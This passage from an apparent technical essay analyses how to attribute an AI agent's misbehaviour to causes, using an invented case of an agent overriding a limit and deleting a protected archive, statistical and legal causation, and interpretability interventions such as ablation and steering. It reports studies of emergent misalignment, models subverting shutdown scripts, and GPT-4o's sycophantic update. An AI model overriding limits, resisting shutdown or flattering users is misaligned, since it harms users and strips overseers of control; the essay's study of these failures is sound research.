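An investigator can test Cheng's rule for combining causes by adding another factor. Suppose that, without P, an urgent warning raises the deletion rate from 6% to 30%. With both P and the warning, Cheng's rule predicts 0.30 + 0.255 × 0.70, or 48%. The earlier rule, which multiplies odds, predicts 74%. A few hundred replays would show which prediction is closer. If the measured rate were 74%, an investigator should not rely on the estimate of 0.85.

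### When another cause gets there first

Stephan and Waldmann (2018), in *Preemption in Singular Causation Judgments*, object to crediting P with the whole second row. P may have been enough for the deletion in those runs without causing it, because a background cause may have deleted the archive first. If α is the probability that this happened when both were enough, the corrected formula is:

> probability that P produced the deletion = 0.255 × (1 − α × 0.06) / 0.30

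If α is 0, the result is still 0.85. It falls to 0.83 when α is 0.5 and to 0.80 when α is 1. The result at 1 equals the excess fraction because that setting attributes the outcome to a background cause in every run where both the property and a background cause were sufficient to produce it.

Stephan and Waldmann also criticise Cheng and Novick's model for ignoring people's uncertainty about how strong the causes are. Their own model allows for this uncertainty, and two experiments on people's judgements supported it. Those experiments are evidence of how people reason about single cases, not of whether they identify the causes correctly. A formula that ignores preemption would, however, be wrong regardless of how people reason.

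The correction is small here because the background causes are weak. If the rates were 80% with P and 60% without it, Cheng's formula would give q = 0.50 and a probability of 0.63 that P produced the deletion. Full preemption would reduce that probability to 0.25.

The investigator still needs a value for α. In *Assessing Singular Causation*, Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann estimate it from causal latencies, the times causes take to produce their effects. A cause that usually works quickly is more likely to preempt a slow one. In *Time and Singular Causation* (2020), they also consider when each cause begins, since a slow cause that starts earlier may still produce the effect first.

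Replays would provide this information for the agent. Suppose that the version without P, if it deletes the archive at all, does so within the first 20 minutes, while clearing out old files. P usually takes effect only after the permitted deletions run out, about two hours into the task. When each would be enough on its own, the ordinary clean-up nearly always comes first, so α is close to 1. But the time of the actual deletion is more informative than α. If the agent deleted the archive after two hours, the ordinary clean-up had probably not been enough in this session, and the probability that P caused the deletion is above 0.80.

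### Powers and the puzzle cases

In *Causal Powers*, the philosopher Hiddleston (2005) extends the account of powers he finds in Cartwright and Cheng. He argues that it best explains several cases that trouble other theories, including preemption, overdetermination and puzzles about whether a cause of a cause is always a cause. He distinguishes generative powers from preventative ones, and a thing's net power from its component powers. Cartwright's pill, for instance, has two opposing component powers and may have almost no net power to affect thrombosis.

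On a causal-powers account, something caused the outcome if its power to produce that outcome succeeded on the occasion. When property P and another factor are each sufficient and neither blocks the other, both can succeed, in which case both are causes. The midnight job that the scheduler cancelled had the power to delete the archive but never exercised it, so we can rule it out without imagining a night on which it didn't run.

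The account is less helpful when both powers start to operate and one finishes first. If the agent and another program are both deleting the archive, an investigator has to look at the order of the erasures to find out which power succeeded. Cheng's formula cannot supply that order because it leaves out α.

### Which sessions to count

These figures all come from replays of one session. Someone defending the model might prefer to count every clean-up task it performs. Suppose the agent deletes a protected archive in 2% of those tasks when it has P and in 1.5% when it doesn't.

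| Sessions counted | Rate with P | Rate without P | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of this session | 30% | 6% | 0.80 |
| All clean-up tasks | 2% | 1.5% | 0.25 |

Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between such groups the reference-class problem. Both rows can be accurate. The lower figures would arise if one clean-up task in 48 resembled this session and the agent deleted a protected archive in 1.4% of the other tasks, with or without P. Then 4,800 tasks with P would include 96 deletions, 30 of them in sessions like this one. P would account for 24 of those 30 and none of the other 66. Its average share would therefore be 24/96, or 0.25, which is the right figure for a deletion about which nothing else is known.

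The investigator knows from the log what kind of session this was, which is a reason to prefer the narrower class. But a class limited to sessions with the same input, surroundings and random numbers contains only one possible result for each version of the model. The rate is then either 0% or 100%, and the investigator faces the same difficulties as with a single replay.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki 2012) shows that splitting the data by other measured factors can narrow the bounds on the probability of necessity. Suppose other users are adding files to the disk in half the replays, and whether they do so is settled before the agent begins.

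| Other users adding files? | Deletions with P | Deletions without P | Lowest probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 58 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.97 |
| no | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| either | 60 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 0.80 without the division, 0.93 with it |

P makes deletions less common when nobody is adding files, so it must prevent some of them, which the totals don't reveal. Dividing the data by whether other users were adding files raises the minimum number of deletions that would not have happened without P from 48 of 60 to 56 of 60. If the log shows that other users were adding files during the session, the probability that this deletion would not have happened without P is at least 0.97. If nobody was, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1.

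As the ringing phone example showed, the factor must not be something that P itself affects, such as whether the agent wrote a plan to empty the archive.

An investigator can divide the sessions in many ways, and by trying enough of them can find a class that gives the answer they want. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts treat choosing a class as a model selection problem, in which statisticians weigh how well a description fits the data against how complicated it is. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) takes a similar approach to the probability of causation. An investigator can also reduce the risk of picking a convenient class by choosing it before running the replays.

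### Combining the rates with the log

The rates give an initial probability, which evidence from the session can raise or lower. In the earlier invented figures, the agent is 25 times as likely to admit overriding a limit if P caused the deletion as if something else did, and about three-quarters as likely to say nothing about the limit. If the initial probability that P caused the deletion is 85%, the odds are 5.7 to 1. An admission multiplies the odds by 25, giving 143 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. Silence about the limit lowers the odds to 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%.

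This calculation can count the same evidence twice. If every replay begins after the agent wrote its admission, the admission is already part of the input and has influenced the deletion rates. The investigator should then either leave the admission out of the later step or start the replays before the agent wrote it.

Reference classes matter here as well. If the starting probability is an excess fraction of 0.25, an admission that is 25 times as likely if P was responsible as if it was not raises the probability only to 89%. Admissions might be much rarer or more common in one kind of task than another, so the figure of 25 has to come from the same kind of sessions as the starting probability.

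### What courts ask

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid distinguishes assessing the "effects of causes", or what an intervention would do in future, from assessing the "causes of effects", or what caused an outcome that has already occurred. Many lawsuits are about the second problem. A developer deciding whether to remove P has the first problem, and the fall from 30% to 6% is the information it needs. The company that lost its archive has the second problem, because it needs to judge whether P caused that loss.

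Dawid argues that the second question, unlike the first, seems to require counterfactual reasoning, and that it is harder to model than people have assumed. In 2014 he, the legal scholar David Faigman and the statistician Stephen Fienberg discussed the difference in an article on fitting science into legal contexts. A scientific witness can answer the first question well without answering the second. An expert who testifies that P raises the deletion rate fivefold has described what P does over many sessions. To apply this to the lost archive, the court must also accept that the replays resemble the session in which it was lost in the relevant respects, and even then the rates give only a range for the probability that P caused the loss.

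In many civil cases in the United States and England, a claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 0.5. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have therefore often required a relative risk above 2, which makes the excess fraction greater than one half. They call this practice conservative. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 0.5, but a lower relative risk does not show that it is below 0.5. In the snake example, the relative risk for withholding the antidote is 1.

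The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised the rule in 1999 as a methodological error that had become a social problem. One difficulty is that a cause can make an outcome happen earlier without making it more common. If the agent without P would have deleted the archive by morning anyway, P might have brought the loss forward by six hours without increasing the number of archives lost by morning. The earlier loss would still matter to a customer who needed a record at midnight.

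The company passes the test on the replay figures, because the excess fraction is 0.80 and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.64, is above one half. If the reference class is all clean-up tasks, the excess fraction is 0.25, and a court applying the doubling rule would reject the claim. The choice of reference class could therefore decide the case before anyone discussed the log. A court using the NESS test would also have to consider runs in which P and a background cause were each enough to produce the outcome, which the excess fraction leaves out.

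Lawmakers have recently tried to address the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation on other grounds. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

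The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for defective products. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- If the claimant has established that the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
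- If proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of the two the claimant cannot prove, or both.
- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court requires, the court presumes that the product is defective.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The company in the invented case could not rely on them, because the directive lets only natural persons claim compensation and excludes data used for professional purposes. The presumptions could apply if the same agent had deleted someone's family photographs from a home server after being told to leave them alone. If the court accepted that P was a defect, it could presume that P caused the loss without calculating a probability, since losing protected files is typical of such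 a defect. The developer would then have to show that something else was responsible, for example that the instruction was no longer in the context by then. An excess fraction of 0.25 over all clean-up tasks would be a poor rebuttal, because it averages over many sessions unlike this one.

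## Changing the property inside the network

The estimate that P accounted for 48 of the 60 deletions assumed that suppressing P changed nothing else in the model, such as the agent's persistence. Researchers can now alter a network's computation partway through in several ways, but their experiments show how hard it is to change one property alone.

### What an intervention must leave alone

Woodward holds that X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would change Y, at least in the circumstances of interest. Such an intervention is "surgical", which means that it can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, gives four conditions. Applied to P and the deletion, they are:

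- (M1) The intervention alone settles whether the model has P, whatever settled it before.
- (M2) The intervention does not affect the deletion by a route that bypasses P.
- (M3) Nothing that leads to the intervention also affects the deletion by a route that bypasses P.
- (M4) The intervention leaves the other causes of the deletion as they were, except those through which P itself acts.

A placebo effect violates M2. If patients recover because a doctor's attention makes them feel better, they will recover after taking a useless drug. Suppressing P violates M2 if it also reduces the agent's persistence. Suppressing P mainly in sessions where the disk had plenty of room would violate M3, because the agent would have had less reason to delete the archive in those sessions anyway.

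How much difference X makes can depend on the values of the other causes, so Woodward defines the size of an effect relative to a background. In the archive case, the background is the recorded session, and an effect measured on other tasks may not carry over to it.

The intervention must also be well defined. Some epidemiologists argue that a causal claim is ambiguous if different ways of manipulating the supposed cause lead to different results. "Suppressing P" is ambiguous in this way, because an engineer could retrain the model, switch off a component or push the activations in some direction, and the archive might survive under one of these and not the others.

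### Four ways to change a network

A language model computes in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer uses the list to compute results that are added to it. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Some of these results come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others come from neurons, which process each token's list separately. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers often look for a property in a direction rather than in a single neuron because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

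In activation patching, the investigator copies an activation from one run into another. In the archive case, the investigator first runs the model on a matched session in which the agent leaves the folder intact, and saves one component's activation. The investigator then reruns the recorded session, replaces that component's activation with the saved value, and lets the later layers compute from it. If the probability of the destructive command falls sharply, the component carried something that affected the command. But the saved value includes everything the component represents about the matched session. If the disk was also emptier in that session, the patch may have transferred that fact without changing P.

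Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter replaces its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input chosen at random. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these replacements are uncontrolled amounts of the same kind of change. They measure the amount using two matched prompts that differ in one respect:

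> λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter sets, m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. When λ is 1, the component keeps its original value on the first prompt. When λ is 0, its value no longer differs between the prompts, and when λ is −1, it has the value from the second prompt.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 when the agent overrides a limit and 2 when it respects one. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a λ of −2. The experimenter meant to remove the signal but has reversed it and pushed the value past 2. If the two values had been 3 and −3, their midpoint would have been zero, and setting the neuron to zero would have removed the signal exactly.

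Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, usually at every token:

> h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the original list of numbers, v is now the direction, and α is the strength, which is negative when the experimenter wants to suppress something. The input still influences the activations, so steering is what causal-inference researchers call a soft intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such interventions to giving people extra income on top of what they already earn. Steering therefore does not meet M1, which requires the intervention to take full control.

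Steering adds a fixed amount, so its effect depends on the starting activations. Suppose the list has two numbers and the first represents P. Subtracting 3 from the first number turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), which removes P's signal. In another session, where the list is (1, 4), the same subtraction gives (−2, 4), which the model may never produce in ordinary use. Strong steering can also make the model write nonsense, which would itself stop an agent from deleting an archive.

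Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, for instance on sessions in which an agent respects its limits. It can alter anything that helps the model imitate those sessions. If the agent in them also asks the operator more questions, the new model probably will too, and it may leave the archive intact for that reason.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used both steering and fine-tuning to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training it to write insecure code. Wang's team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct,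 obviously incorrect or subtly incorrect answers. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts and had another model grade the replies. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This second network learns to express activations as combinations of a few directions, called features or latents, from a large set. The researchers started with 2.1 million latents and kept the 1,000 whose activity on the 44 prompts had risen most after training on bad answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent.

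The most effective of the ten features, named "toxic persona", was most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a feature related to satire could produce factual errors. Each misaligned copy had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. The toxic persona feature is therefore at best one of several causes of what those copies did.

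Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the misalignment by further training. They trained a copy that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code for 35 steps, which left 0.1% of its replies misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading and does less to undo the original training. If the archive survives after an investigator fine-tunes the agent, P may still be present but confined to fewer situations.

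The feature could also be active without any visible misbehaviour. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The feature is therefore useful as an early warning, but finding it active in a model does not show that it affected a particular reply.

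### Steering four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported similar experiments on four models with public weights. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a second copy on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, excludes changes that come merely from learning about the field. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the field, while the copies trained on good answers almost never did.

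They then picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steered the well-trained copies with them. About a fifth of these features induced misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the harmful training produced. Like Wang and colleagues, they allowed at most 10% incoherent replies.

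Strong steering with any feature might disturb a model enough to produce bad replies. To check this, Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 features chosen at random from those that the harmful training had changed most. They took the highest misalignment rate each feature reached within the limit on incoherence and averaged these rates. The table gives the results for three of the models.

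| Model | Misaligned after harmful training | Selected features, average | Random features, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The random features served as a control. They disturbed the network in a similar way to the selected features but had almost no effect, so the content of the selected features mattered. The features that training had changed most were not the ones that steered best. A large change in a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature caused the new behaviour.

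Suppression gave less consistent results. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature brought the misaligned copies down to about 1% in all three fields. But subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to remove it across the fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a feature induces misalignment in the same way as the training did. So a feature that can produce a behaviour may not be what produces it in a given model.

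They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. Finding the training documents that activate P most is therefore not enough to show where P came from.

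### When other components compensate

Removing a component can have little effect on a model's output even if the component contributed a lot to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was incomplete.

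A well-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

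A backup of this kind is hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement taken of it before the main heads are removed. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much their importance grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking no longer picked out the backups when they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed rather than on the amount of damage.

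Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of those neurons' signal and watched what 81 later directions did. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and the responses followed a nearly straight line:

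> contribution = own + γλ

Each direction has a fixed γ, which was negative for 52 of the 68. Those 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, were therefore already pushing against the main neurons before the ablation. On this view, ablating the main neurons removes the signal that the counterweight was opposing, rather than activating a helper.

Suppose the main neurons add 10 to the network's score for the right answer, a counterweight to them subtracts 4, and the rest of the network adds 3, for a total of 9. When the main neurons are removed, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the total falls to 3. The measured drop is 6, although the main neurons contributed 10.

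The evidence for counterweights comes from one simple task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their link to words for truth and falsity. The straight line holds only within the range of values the models normally produce. On the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, so some heads that look like dormant backups may instead be counterweights whose opposition disappears.

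A dormant backup resembles the scheduled job that would have deleted the archive at midnight, while a counterweight resembles the refrigeration unit in Geach's heated room. In both cases, an experimenter can prevent the compensation by holding the other components at their original values. In the invented example, this keeps the counterweight at −4, so the total falls from 9 to −1 and the loss is the full 10. Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had selected, and the model's preference for the right name then dropped sharply. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also allows a backup to be held at its actual value.

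P may therefore have contributed to the deletion even if the agent still deletes the archive after someone ablates P's direction.

### One push, different results

On a causal-powers account, P should make the same sort of contribution across situations. Average rates are a weak test of this. Vetter and colleagues asked eight questions and took 30 replies to each, so a misalignment rate of 62.08% corresponds to 149 of 240 replies. The feature might have produced about 19 misaligned replies to every question, or nearly 30 to each of five questions and none to the other three. Both patterns give the same overall rate, but only the first suggests a stable contribution. An investigator should therefore report results for each type of input, especially inputs like the one in the recorded session.

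Results that vary between fields support the same conclusion, since a feature that suppresses bad medical advice may have little effect on bad legal advice. Ahmad and colleagues found more stability, as their γ values for true statements largely agreed with those for false ones. But true and false statements of the same form are much more alike than tasks such as clearing a disk and booking a flight.

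A direction may also have more than one function. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is active both on offensive quotations from characters in ordinary text and on attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of the top misalignment features are more similar than those of random features, so pushing the model along one also moves it some way along the others. Suppressing P's direction will also make the agent calmer if it overlaps with a direction for urgency. The investigator can check for such side effects by measuring behaviour that should stay the same, such as how many permitted files the agent deletes and how long it works before giving up.

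### Several explanations of one network

An investigator who says that a direction represents P needs a theory of what the network is computing, and more than one theory may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found several parts of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of each part. More than one algorithm also matched the network's response to interventions, and they could locate the same algorithm in several places.

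The difference can affect a claim about causes. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Either way, the answer is 0 when both inputs are 1. On the first account, a step that detected "both" caused the 0, but the second account has no such step.

Researchers often compare networks with algorithms using causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network always has the same result, after translation, as the matching intervention on the algorithm. For the agent, the algorithm might have one variable for "the folder is protected" and another for "override the limit". A researcher copies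 the value of "override" from one session to another in the algorithm, does the same to the matching activations, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the outputs agree.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, a complicated enough map can assign each input's activations whatever value the algorithm needs. On the task with Mary and John, they matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task.

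Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which amounts to looking for each variable in a direction or a small set of directions. Sutter and colleagues accept that this removes the problem, but object that it relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and they cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies in part that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation acting as a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. It treats the choice of which maps to allow as inseparable from the choice of which interventions on the network should count as evidence.

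Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so a match that needs only a simple map indicates something the network has learned. An investigator can also apply the same method to a copy of the agent with random weights. If the investigator can find "override the limit" just as easily in that copy, finding it in the agent is no evidence of P.

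Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent future deletions, since any explanation that leads to a reliable fix will do. It is less helpful to someone asking why the archive was lost. An explanation in which the agent overrode the limit and one in which it misclassified the folder could predict equally well, but only one of them involves P.

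### Whether a network is modular

Woodward's intervention seems to require that one can change a cause without disturbing the rest of the system. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) denies that causal systems generally allow this. She calls a system modular, roughly, when each effect has a cause of its own that affects nothing else in the system. Her counterexample is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing inside a working toaster can move one without the other. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, every bomb could be defused, and no device could be sealed so that reaching one part disturbs every part.

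The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that complete causes include helping factors, such as the bolt between the toaster's lever and rack, and that different effects rarely share all of these. Cartwright answered that the bolt is part of what makes the object this kind of toaster, not one of the causes operating inside it. Pearl argued that claims about what would have happened are ambiguous without modularity. Cartwright answered that any rule that always gives a yes or no removes the ambiguity, whether or not the system is modular. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward reconstructed their argument in response to her criticisms but remained unconvinced by some of them.

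A neural network is modular in a way that a toaster is not, because software can overwrite any single activation and leave every other formula in the network unchanged. Self-repair is compatible with this modularity if Ahmad and colleagues are right that a counterweight follows the same rule before and after an ablation and only its input changes. The counterweight's response does not violate M4 either, because the counterweight is an effect of the component that the experimenter removed. However, a customer who can only send the model prompts cannot overwrite activations, and so is in the same position as someone outside Cartwright's sealed device.

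But P is not a single activation. If P and persistence depend on the same weights, they may be joined as firmly as the rack and the lever. Even if every number can be changed separately, there may be no change that removes P and leaves persistence intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an interventionist can accept causal claims that nobody can test by intervention, provided there is a fact about what the intervention would do. There may be no such fact if the change makes no sense, as with turning a raven into a lizard. An investigator may not know whether "this model, as persistent as before but without P" makes sense, because that depends on how the network is built.

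Cartwright also explains how to manage without modularity. Doctors who test a drug don't search for a way to administer it that has no psychological effect. They give the control group something with the same psychological effect and compare the two groups. More generally, if an experimenter knows how much an intervention affects the outcome by other routes, the experimenter can subtract it:

> effect through P = total effect − effect by other routes

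Suppressing P lowered the deletion rate from 30% to 6%, a total effect of 24 percentage points. Suppose another experiment reduces the agent's persistence by the same amount without affecting P, and this alone lowers the rate by 10 points. If the two effects add, P accounts for the other 14 points. The excess fraction is then 0.14/0.30, or 0.47, which is below the "more likely than not" standard that the company's evidence had comfortably met. Cartwright derives the subtraction only for linear systems. The effects may not add in a network, so the investigator should also test both changes together.

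### What steering can show about the lost archive

Suppose an investigator adds P's direction to the agent's activations, and the agent then deletes protected folders in 90% of test sessions, while random directions of the same strength have no effect. This result means something different under each account of causation.

On the regularity account, pairs of steered and unsteered sessions are the right kind of evidence because they differ in one factor. But that factor is artificial steering, which was absent from the session in which the archive was lost. The pattern applies to that session only if P's direction was comparably active there without steering.

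Someone who believes in causal powers can accept the experiment as good evidence that whatever the direction represents can lead to forbidden deletions. But the experiment does not show that this power was exercised in the recorded session.

On the counterfactual account, adding P is the wrong experiment, because the claim is about what would have happened without P, not with more of it. Subtracting the direction while replaying the recorded session is a closer test. If the archive is still lost, the investigator has to check whether other components compensated for the subtraction before concluding that P was not an actual cause.

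The steering shows a mechanist that activity in this direction can be a step towards a deletion. Patching can then show which later components respond to it and how they affect the command. The mechanist still needs evidence that these steps took place on the night in question.

Showing that steering P can produce a deletion does not establish, on any of the four accounts, that P produced this one. If the instruction about the archive had dropped out of the context, P played no part in the loss, however well steering worked in the laboratory.

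An experiment on the recorded session is more informative. The investigator measures how active P's direction was just before the fatal command. Suppose its activity is normally between 0 and 2 when the agent respects a limit, but was 7 in this session. The investigator sets it to 1, keeps the input the same and reuses the original random draws. If the probability of the fatal command falls from 30% to 1%, and changes of the same size in random directions leave it near 30%, the direction probably mattered on this occasion. Reusing the draws also shows whether the agent would have issued the command anyway. If the activity was instead 1.5 throughout the session, evidence that raising it to 20 causes deletions has little bearing on what happened.

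Even a clear result is about a direction that the investigator has labelled "P", and the label may be wrong. It is justified if the same direction becomes active when the agent breaks other limits to finish other tasks, and stays inactive when the agent deletes large files that it is allowed to delete. If the direction becomes active before any large deletion, permitted or not, the investigator has found part of how the agent deletes things, which the agent would need to do its job properly.

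## How published investigations attributed real failures

The archive case is invented, so its investigator can replay the session as often as needed. People who investigate real failures have had to work with incomplete records, models they could no longer run and, in one case, far more text than they could read. They have also had to choose a property to blame, such as self-preservation or laziness. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on diagnosing models, defines a model's motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain its behaviour in many contexts. By that definition, a motive is a property like P, and an investigator needs the same kinds of evidence for it.

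### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of trials despite an instruction not to interfere.

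One candidate property is self-preservation, a tendency to keep running whatever the task. Another is a tendency to finish the current task, which a shutdown would interrupt. The behaviour might also come from the prompt, because a model told to solve the problems and allow a shutdown may misjudge which instruction takes priority.

Palisade tried to remove that doubt by changing the wording of the prompt. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), the later prompts told the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and the last added that this instruction took priority over all others. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script under the clearest prompt.

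In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined the test and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. They concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

So Gemini's resistance depended on the wording, but a property of the model could also be a cause, as the permission and P both were in the archive case. A weak tendency towards self-preservation predicts the same result, because it would also give way to a firm enough instruction. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter argued that such a tendency fits the data better than ambiguity does. On this view, staying on appears in the models' reasoning as useful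 for many goals, but not as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction.

In reply, another commenter distinguished two forms of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can all give a system a reason to stay on. In the narrow form, a system has a reason to prevent a shutdown because it would stop the task at hand. In the general form, training has produced a tendency to stay on whether or not a task is at stake. The commenter thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results but did not rule out the general one. Moving the shutdown to a point after the last problem would help to separate the two, because only a model with the general tendency would still resist.

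One of Palisade's results counts against ambiguity as the whole explanation. Developers usually train models to prioritize the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, over user messages. If the models resisted shutdown only because it was unclear which instruction took priority, putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt should have made them more likely to obey it. Instead, they were consistently less likely to obey it there. This evidence is not strong, because an instruction may also have less influence when it is further from the task.

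*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Under Yablo's rule of proportionality, trials with maths problems support only a tendency about as broad as the conditions tested.

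### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later.

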